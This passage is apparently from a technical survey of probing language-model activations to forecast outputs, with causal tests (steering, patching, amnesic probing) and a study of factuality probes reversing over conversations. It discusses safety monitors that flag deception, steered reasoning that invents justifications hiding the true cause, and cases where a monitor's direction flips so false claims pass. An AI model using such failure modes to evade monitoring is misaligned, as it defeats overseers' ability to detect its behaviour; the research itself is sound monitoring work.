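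They score the forecasts by the share of variance explained. If Āᵢ is the average over the four answers to prompt i, μ̂ᵢ the forecast and Ā the average over all prompts, then

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖μ̂ᵢ − Āᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖Āᵢ − Ā‖².

For example, if each activation is a single number and three prompts have true averages of 1, 3 and 8, the overall average is 4. The squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. If the forecasts are 2, 3 and 7, the squared errors add up to 2, and R² is 1 − 2/26 ≈ 0.92. Always forecasting the overall average would give an R² of 0.

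| Forecaster | New prompts of the same kind | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reads the last prompt token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Neural network, reads the prompt in 32 segments | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |

These forecasters were not trained on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that cause unexpected behaviour, or on IFEval, whose prompts give precise instructions to follow. They are less accurate on both, but their forecasts remain informative. For 94.6% of the IFEval prompts, the network's forecast was closer to that prompt's real answer average than to any of the other 540. The same kind of match succeeded for 53.1% of the WeirdChat prompts, with 2,660 candidates.

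The network has 134 million parameters, which is large for a probe. The linear version is closer to a small probe, and it loses more of its accuracy on the new kinds of prompt.

An answer's average activation depends heavily on its subject, which is usually the same as the question's. An experiment by He and Jiralerspong helps measure how much of the forecast comes from the prompt alone. They gave the forecaster the prompt activations of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had it predict the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B. With 100,000 training prompts, R² was 0.806, compared with 0.856 when the forecaster used Qwen3.5-9B's own activations. For answers by Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 0.819 with Qwen2.5's activations and 0.846 with Gemma's own. They present this as evidence that forecasts can transfer between models. It also serves as a strong text-only baseline, since Qwen2.5's activations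 contain no information about the other models' weights. By this measure, about 94% of the variance that the Qwen3.5 forecast explains can be predicted from another model's activations on the same prompt.

The remaining part could still matter for safety if it contained the rare answers that worry developers. To test this, He and Jiralerspong trained probes to recognise unwanted behaviour in real answer activations, then applied them to the forecasts for WeirdChat prompts. They had added other WeirdChat prompts to the forecasters' training data, so this was not an out-of-domain test. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, labelled the real answers. For all four groups of behaviour, including deception and self-harm, probing the network's forecasts identified unwanted answers more precisely than a probe trained directly on the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. Both methods read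 activations, so the comparison doesn't show how well a text-only predictor would have done.

Some of the forecasters also predict how much the answers to one prompt will vary, which is harder than predicting the average. On new prompts of the familiar kind, the best forecaster's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the observed variation, but the predicted variation was about 1.5 times the observed variation. On WeirdChat, the correlation fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, and the predicted variation was nearly twice what was observed. For Gemma 4, the best correlation was only 0.37, even though forecasts of the average were accurate. A developer who wants to know whether one answer in a hundred will be harmful needs the variation as well as the average. With four answers per prompt, an event that rare usually doesn't appear.

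### Forecasting what other runs would do

Levy and colleagues also forecast variation, but in final answers instead of activations. Their predictor reads one complete run (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer) and forecasts the results of future runs. Their main model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and the tasks are checking factual claims against Wikipedia evidence and solving logic puzzles and mathematical word problems.

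One target is how likely the model is to repeat its answer, estimated from 10 runs of each prompt. If n runs give a usable answer and c of them, including the run being labeled, give the same answer as that run, its label is (c − 1)/(n − 1). If all 10 answers are usable and c is 7, the label is 6/9, or about 0.67. The formula subtracts 1 from both counts because a run always agrees with itself.

The other target is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. Levy and colleagues remove one part, such as a piece of evidence or a statement in a puzzle, and run the shortened prompt 10 times. The label is (c₀ − c₁)/c₀, where c₀ is the share of original runs that give the original answer and c₁ is the share of shortened runs that do. Negative values are set to 0. If removing a piece of evidence reduces the share from 0.9 to 0.3, the label is again 0.67. They keep only prompts where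 the original answer appears in at least 70% of the original runs, so that random variation doesn't hide the effect of the removal. This target is especially relevant to changing contexts because it depends on what the model would do with a different prompt.

The forecaster is a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model with a small prediction network attached. Levy and colleagues train all of its weights, so it is not a probe in the usual sense. They compare it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which estimate the same quantities from the same text without training. They also compare it with two signals from a single location in the original model, which are the probability the model gave to its final answer (for repeated answers) and the attention from the final answer to each part (for removed parts). Levy and colleagues call these signals "single-location probes", but neither is trained,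 so their low scores don't show that a trained linear probe would fail.

The table below adds several variants of the forecaster that Levy and colleagues trained as controls. All scores are Spearman correlations for OLMo. The full forecaster's score is a range because the controls used a slightly different version of it.

| Predictor | Effect of removing parts | Repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
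| Full forecaster | 0.723–0.731 | 0.568–0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 reading the text | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| Forecaster that sees only the prompt | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Forecaster that starts from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Original model unchanged, only the added network trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |
| Single-location signal | 0.160 | 0.129 |

The forecaster given only the prompt is a strong text-only baseline, but the full forecaster clearly beats it on both targets, so a complete run contains useful information that the prompt doesn't. For repeated answers, much of that information is in the reasoning, since a forecaster given only the prompt and the answer scored 0.316. For removed parts, leaving out the reasoning lowered the score only from 0.723 to 0.714.

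The variant that leaves the original model unchanged is the closest to an ordinary probe, although its added network is larger and, for repeated answers, can use every token of the run. It beats the prompt-only forecaster on repeated answers but does much worse on removed parts. It also does no better than the forecaster that started from random weights, which could only learn patterns in the text. Each of these controls was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the original activations make these forecasts easier than the text of the run does. Forecasts improve when the forecaster starts from the trained weights and training then adjusts all of them.

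The advantage over the frontier models is also uneven. On removed parts it is small, though statistically detectable. On repeated answers it comes mainly from the logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627, GPT-5.4 0.245 and Claude 0.069. On factual claims, Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster (0.607 against 0.580), and even the answer's own probability scored 0.495. Every score was low on the word problems, where the forecaster's 0.140 was the highest. The overall gap on repeated answers was larger for a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, where the forecaster scored 0.740 and Claude 0.267. Asking OLMo to read its own run and estimate its chance of repeating the answer didn't help much, giving a correlation of at most 0.159.

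Levy and colleagues tested transfer by training a forecaster on two of the three datasets and applying it to the third. They applied it first unchanged, then after up to about 600 more training steps on the third dataset.

| New dataset | Removing parts, unchanged | After more training | Repeating the answer, unchanged | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
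| Logic puzzles | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Word problems | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Forecasts about removed parts carry over partly to a new task. Forecasts about repeated answers barely carry over, and on logic puzzles the unchanged forecaster does about as well as guessing. Six hundred steps is a small number, but to get labels for them, the developer has to run the model many times on the new task. The developer will then have directly measured what the forecaster was supposed to predict for hundreds of prompts.

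Smaller changes reduced performance less. A forecaster trained without any claims about numbers still beat both frontier models on such claims. Levy and colleagues also adapted the removed-parts forecaster to predict whether the model would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt. It scored 0.800 on 610 runs with unfamiliar kinds of hint, compared with 0.768 for Claude. These runs came from only 122 questions, so the difference is uncertain.

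### How far ahead and what kind of target

Scores from these studies can't be plotted on one curve, because AUROC, rank correlation and share of variance measure different things. The effect of lead time is clearest within a study that varies it.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sentences from an artificial grammar, then used probes to predict the tokens the models would generate at increasing distances. They trained a separate probe for each distance. Each probe was a two-layer neural network that read the activations from every layer of a 0.3-billion-parameter model at every token so far. Accuracy was clearly above chance only for the next token and showed no stable pattern at greater distances. Probes that predicted later activations instead of tokens were equally uninformative.

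They add that a larger probe would not settle the question, because it could memorise peculiarities of the dataset and learn a relation that the language model itself doesn't compute. They argue this without measuring it, but Hewitt and Liang's experiment with random tags shows that it can happen. A simpler explanation for the negative result is that the grammar has several ways to continue a sentence, selected at random, so distant tokens may depend mostly on selections that come later in the run. If so, even a perfect forecaster could predict little about those tokens.

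Instead of using probes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed the activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. On the grammar, the information that the activations before generation carried about the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. By contrast, in models they trained to find a path through a network of numbered points, the early activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The prompt in this task lists all the connections, so some of that information may describe the prompt. But the early activations also carried more information about a correct path that the model didn't choose than about a false path in the same prompt, 7.6 times more for short paths and about 1.5 times more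 for long ones. A mere copy of the prompt would not obviously favour the correct path. These ratios can't be converted into forecasting accuracy, and the method gives averages over a dataset, not results for individual prompts.

The kind of target seems to matter more than the number of tokens. Suppose a forecaster predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, and one wrong token changes the rest of the sentence. It gets all of a ten-token run right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and all of a fifty-token run right about 0.5% of the time. The subject of the answer is much more stable, because most of the possible sentences share it. This explains how He and Jiralerspong can forecast the average activation of an answer with thousands of tokens while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues can't forecast the third token of an artificial sentence. Correctness is in between, since many different solutions lead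 to the right answer but one mistake can ruin any of them.

If David's probe mainly detects the difficulty of the question, that would also explain why it hardly improves as the answer gets nearer, because the prompt already fixes the difficulty. A probe that followed the model's progress should become more accurate as mistakes appear in the reasoning. The scores for David's probe within the easy and hard groups do rise between the fourth and the thirty-second token, so it may partly follow progress too.

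In all the maths, chat and logic experiments, the model wrote its answer without receiving any new message from a user or a tool. A lead time of 4,000 tokens in these experiments therefore means 4,000 tokens of the model's own text.

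## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe may forecast a model's output because the signal it reads helps produce that output, or because something earlier in the context produces both the signal and the output. Recorded runs can't separate these cases, since the forecast is right in either one. An experimenter can separate them by changing the signal mid-run while leaving the text as it is. If the output then changes as the probe's reading would predict, the signal helps produce the output.

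### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector to the activation. The researcher finds a direction v, often the difference in means, then runs the model on a new prompt and replaces the activation h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers then compute with h′ instead of h. The magnitude of α scales the change, and its sign determines whether the change injects or suppresses the concept. For h = (3, 1) and v = (2, −1), α = 1 gives (5, 0) and α = −1 gives (1, 2).

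Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction. If d is a vector of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

With h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2.6, so h′ = h − 2.6d = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of h′ with d is zero, so a probe along d can no longer read anything.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second output then resembles the first, the copied activation carried information that the model uses.

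Any large change to an activation can disrupt the output, so these tests need a control. Researchers usually repeat the intervention with a random or unrelated vector of similar size.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early form of the ablation test. They tested whether BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses grammatical properties that probes can read. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they passed the stripped activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had predicted words with 94% accuracy before the removal.

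| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
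| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes were good at identifying where phrases start (always guessing the most common label gives 59% accuracy), but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random dimensions is nearly as destructive. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

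Deleting a probe's directions can also delete features of other concepts, as Kumar and colleagues later showed. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct value of the removed property and retraining its last part. Accuracy returned to over 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 74%. The retraining itself can add three or four points, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect of restoring the property.

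In the test in the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that whether a model uses a property can depend on the form of the input.

### A tool-use decision before the reasoning

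Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied steering to the decision whether to call an external tool, which matters for AI agents. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test prompts, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the activation just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set and above 0.90 in the fourth.

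They don't compare the probe with a text-only baseline, which could do well here because some When2Call prompts offer no tools and some BFCL prompts offer only tools that don't fit the request. The steering experiment is therefore more informative than the AUROC.

Their steering vector was the difference in mean activations between runs that ended in a tool call and runs that didn't, measured before the reasoning. They then used it to try to reverse the model's decision on 100 new prompts per condition. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the weakest and strongest settings.

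| Model and test set | Suppressing a tool call | Injecting a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. But many decisions did not change even under the strongest steering, and stronger suppression had little effect on GLM's tool calls on When2Call.

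Steering also changed the written reasoning. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play music. With the tool-call vector added, it writes reasoning that ends in setting the volume to 100. When injection changed Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, the reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens on average. When injection didn't change the decision, the length stayed almost the same. Suppression lengthened the reasoning even when the model kept its decision, from 208 tokens to 477.

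Two other language models compared Qwen3-4B's reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases where steering had changed the model's decision, and in 53 of these they found that the steered response relied on invented facts, values or user intentions. Someone who read only the reasoning would get a plausible explanation that left out the actual cause, which was the steering.

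Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models encode the decision before they reason. The probe supports this, but the steering is weaker evidence than it seems. Although the vector comes from activations before the reasoning, they added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. The result therefore shows that the direction influences the decision when the vector is added throughout the run, but not that the state before the reasoning determines the decision. On When2Call, steering changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off, perhaps because reasoning gives the vector hundreds more tokens to act on. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would be a better test of the early signal.

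### Rhymes that can be read in advance

*Where's the Plan?* tests the early signal more directly, using rhyming couplets. The prompt contains the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model writes the second. The paper trains probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appears.

As a negative control, it trains similar probes on the models' continuations of ordinary text. These probes become less accurate with each extra token of lead time, and at eight tokens they do no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, the probes at the line break do far better at about the same distance. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, they also clearly beat probes on second-line tokens, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. This advantage appears in Gemma-3 models of every size,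 but it is not clear in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The patching experiment uses five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". It copies activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counts how often the second line then rhymes with "fear", with 20 samples per pair. The table gives the results of patching every layer at once.

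| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected up to 63% of its rhymes, though the test used only five pairs and the 95% confidence interval was 48% to 78%. Steering the largest model of each family showed the same pattern.

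In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe's reading at the line break and the rhyme have a common cause, the word "fright". Attention carries information about that word to the line break, where the probe reads it, but the model attends to the word itself when it writes the rhyme. A probe at the line break can still forecast the rhyme, because nobody overwrites activations in ordinary use. The forecast depends on two links, from the word to the line break and from the word to the rhyme, and a new context could break either one. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the information the probe reads at the line break helps produce the rhyme.

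### Readable during training, but not steerable

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun looked for the point at which a readable signal also becomes one that steering can use. The lag in the title is measured over the model's training, not over the tokens of a run. Xun took six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. At each stage, he measured how well a probe could read the correct answer from the activations, how well the model's own output scores identified it, and whether adding the probe's direction to the activation raised the answer's score. He compared the steering effect e with the effects of random directions of the same size:

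z = (e − average random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects).

A value between −2 and 2 counted as no effect.

The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000, but the output improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. Steering had a detectable effect in only five of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the correct answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it helped, but that effect was gone by step 16,000. With this cutoff for a detectable effect, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects in 48 combinations.

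Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The experiments do show signals that can be read but not used for steering, but no model had a detectable steering effect at the end of training, so they don't show representations later becoming causal. Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 cases he counted, but he selected those cases by the order of their milestones. The results for both of his preregistered hypotheses about timing were indeterminate, and by his own rule, a replication on two OLMo-2 models counts only as weak support.

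These results support Xun's point that a probe can be useful for monitoring a model without being useful for steering it, but they don't indicate which token of a conversation a monitor should read. The other two studies give better guidance on that. The tool-use probes were less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning than before it began, then became almost perfect by the end, so waiting a little longer doesn't always help. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on the activation at the last word up to about layer 30, and on the activation at the line break in later layers. The best position to read can therefore differ between models and layers, and patching can locate it.

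### Why a failed intervention proves little

Xun steered along the probe's own weights, which may be the wrong direction to push. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between a probe-like one, which adjusts for variation within each class, and the difference in means. They set the strength of every push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. They calculated their directions from a formula instead of training them, so the result may not carry over exactly to Xun's probes. It still makes his null results weaker evidence that the models ignore the signal.

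Redundancy can also hide a cause. *Where's the Plan?* traces the line-break signal in Gemma-3-27B to a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, but patching the five that attended most strongly to the rhyme word redirected 46% of the rhymes. Testing only single heads would have suggested that none of them mattered. Elazar and colleagues reduce this risk by removing directions until no linear probe can find the property, though this does more damage to everything else.

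*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe could read a truth signal perfectly, but that steering along this signal produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The model gave no truthful answers without steering either, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

### Why a successful one can mislead

Steering can push a model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In their small example, a network chooses class A if any of three units is active. One of the units computes

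max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This unit is zero for all four. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5 and the other two units are zero, so steering has switched the answer to A through a unit that never takes part in a natural decision. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives A in some contexts and a third answer in others.

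Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases in real language models on simple grammar tasks. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, when they used a method that learns what to patch and barred it from using the model's usual direction. Their check often misses cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural, so these figures may be too low.

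The problem is more serious for the tool-use experiment. Its steering vector is the full average gap between the two groups of prompts, and the strongest settings multiply that gap by 12 or, for GLM on BFCL, by 30. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to move an activation that far. In the three combinations where the weakest setting was four times the gap, that setting changed 3% to 16% of decisions, so the signal could have little influence at its normal strength. The problem is less serious for the rhyme experiment, which copies activations the model produced itself, although it puts them in a different context.

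### What causal evidence adds to a forecast

A probe can rely on some features that affect the model's output and others that have little effect on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B down into smaller features and removes them in groups. Removing features that matter to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that matter only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

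Predictions from a probe that reads a feature merely correlated with the cause of the output fail once a new context breaks that correlation, whereas predictions from a probe that reads the cause itself hold for as long as the model continues to use it. Interventions can distinguish the two kinds of feature even when the probes perform equally well in training.

A probe can use a causal direction without losing much accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a strong effect on later computation. These probes have a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes, and work much better for steering.

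Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal features also predict better when the context changes. In one of their five tasks, the model judges whether a price lies between two limits, and the new context replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. They first used patching to find the part of the activation that carries an intermediate result. To assess the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied this part into runs on prompts that the model answers correctly. If those runs then produced the same answer as the model gave to the new prompt, they predicted that the answer was right. Under changed conditions, this method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes chosen without causal evidence. It requires a task whose mechanism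 researchers have already worked out, and they have rarely done this for the behaviour that safety monitors look for.

The result of a causal test also holds only for the contexts tested. A new context can change both what a feature correlates with and how the model uses it, and in some experiments the effect of steering reverses within a single conversation. Causal evidence reduces the risk that a forecast depends on a coincidental correlation, but the forecast can still fail if the mechanism changes.

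## What happens to representations during a conversation

Every turn of a conversation, including the model's own replies, changes the context the model reads next. Someone who fits a probe on single questions and applies it at turn ten assumes that the probe's direction still represents the same concept. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They found that the direction can reverse within a few turns, so that false answers score as more factual than true ones.

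### Measuring factuality at each turn

Lampinen and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, with two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", cover basic science and the model's identity, and their answers shouldn't depend on the conversation. Conversation-relevant questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), concern the conversation's topic. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes".

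They ran each question twice, once with "Yes" supplied as the answer and once with "No", and saved the activation at the answer token. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. To test the probe at a later point in the conversation, they put the conversation up to that point before each question.

They summarise the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's logit for answer a to question q, a⁺ the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one, then

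margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Here is an invented example with two questions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, no conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Question 2, no conversation | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The margin falls from 6 to −3. A negative margin means the wrong answers score higher overall, though a few large reversals can outweigh many unchanged questions. The margin also doesn't reflect shifts that affect both answers equally. In one experiment, for example, all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. Such a shift would affect a monitor with a fixed threshold even if the margin stayed the same.

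### Opposite day

The simplest test was a three-turn script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies then claim that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the script, the probe cleanly separated right and wrong answers to held-out questions. The announcement alone weakened the separation, and the two false answers reversed it. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced both reversals in Qwen3-14B, with more noise.

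These probes may never have measured factuality. Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so in ordinary contexts the factual answer is also the answer the model should give, and a probe could have learned to detect either property. In the opposite-day context, the model should give a false answer instead. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on generic questions from both the empty context and the opposite-day context, labelling answers by the real facts in each. This selects a direction that still classifies correct answers as factual when the prompt demands wrong ones, and they used it for the main experiments.

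### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments used two conversations that other people or models had written. In one, from earlier research, a user discusses consciousness with a chatbot. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included the second because the answers to its questions are less disputed than the answer to whether a language model is conscious. They replayed each conversation to Gemma as if Gemma had written the chatbot's side.

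In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for conversation-relevant questions became negative. Training on opposite day therefore did not prevent the probe from failing in an ordinary conversation, and the original probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions within these conversations, which favours layers where generic questions are stable. But generic questions were more stable than relevant ones at every layer where the probe could detect factuality, starting about a third of the way through the network.

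The model's own answers changed too. The table gives the share that were right.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

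Gemma might process scripted replies differently from its own, so Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, changing the user's messages only where needed to fit its replies. The representations reversed in a similar way, which suggests that the script did not cause the reversal, though this test covered only one topic.

The reversal varied with the type of conversation and the size of the model. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations hardly changed, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them only somewhat more. The reversal was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter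 Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so the trend doesn't establish that scale itself causes the reversal.

Finding the direction without labels didn't make the probes more reliable. Lampinen and colleagues ran the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. On questions about the topic of a long conversation, these probes usually performed at or below chance. Many also performed below chance on generic questions, which the supervised probe had continued to classify correctly.

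### Truth and the next answer

A reversed direction is useless for checking facts. If a developer stops conversations whenever the probe classifies a statement as non-factual, the model can make false claims about chakras without being stopped, and a correction would end the conversation. But the probe's scores may help predict what the model will say next. After the chakras conversation, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual, and the model answered every chakra question wrong. The probe still scored generic facts correctly, and the model still got 95% of them right.

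The retrained direction broadly matched the model's answers after the two conversations, but not on opposite day. There, the model got only 11.8% of general facts right, while the direction was selected to put the true answers on the factual side. The probe therefore does not simply measure the model's next answer, and a developer who knew only its score could not tell which case applied.

One property that fits both cases is the current speaker's sincere belief. A person playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth, while a character who preaches about chakras presumably believes the sermon. Sincere belief would be one of the rival properties that Levinstein and Herrmann warn about. Adding opposite-day examples rules out "what the instructions require" but not sincere belief. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require contexts in which a sincere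 speaker is wrong for other reasons.

The study also doesn't test forecasting directly. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation after supplying the answer, so the reading comes no earlier than the output. The table compares averages over whole sets of questions, so it doesn't show whether the questions that reversed in the activations are the ones the model got wrong.

There is some evidence that the margin doesn't always match the model's answers. Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its earlier replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the right answers but stayed below chance. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that playing the critic might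 make the model less confident in its other answers.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that predicts whether the answer to a generic question is yes, using the token before the answer, where intervention can still affect the output. Steering along this direction pushed the model towards answering yes to chakra questions in an empty context, but towards no after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect had the same sign before and after the conversation. Steering that works in one long context may therefore fail in another. The experiment can't show whether the factuality direction from the main experiments affects what the model says, because that direction comes from a different token.

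Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. They chose extreme conversations to make any change visible. Asking a test question may also shift the representations. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that reverses the representations.

### Playing a role or updating a belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, meaning that the representations fit the part the model is currently playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The swings during the argument support this interpretation, since a real change in the model's view of its own consciousness wouldn't be expected to reverse at every turn. The similar effects of replayed and real conversations also support it, as does the weak effect of stories clearly presented as fiction.

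Another account treats the changes as updates to a belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that a model infers which of several hidden concepts, such as a personality, best explains the text so far. Each new example is evidence for or against the concept, while steering changes how likely the model considers it before any evidence. For a context with N examples of a concept and steering of strength m, their formula is

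log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The constant b is the starting log odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each additional example count for less. Researchers fit all four constants (a, b, γ and α) to the model's behaviour. If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds without steering are √N − 4.

| Examples in the context | Log odds | Probability of an answer that fits the concept |
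|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 |

As the number of examples grows, the model's behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves the halfway point of this change from 16 examples to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely choice, with a correlation of 0.97. The fitting data included the same personas at the same context lengths, so this is a much easier test than predicting an unfamiliar conversation. The formula describes averages over many contexts, and the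 examples within each context all fit the same persona.

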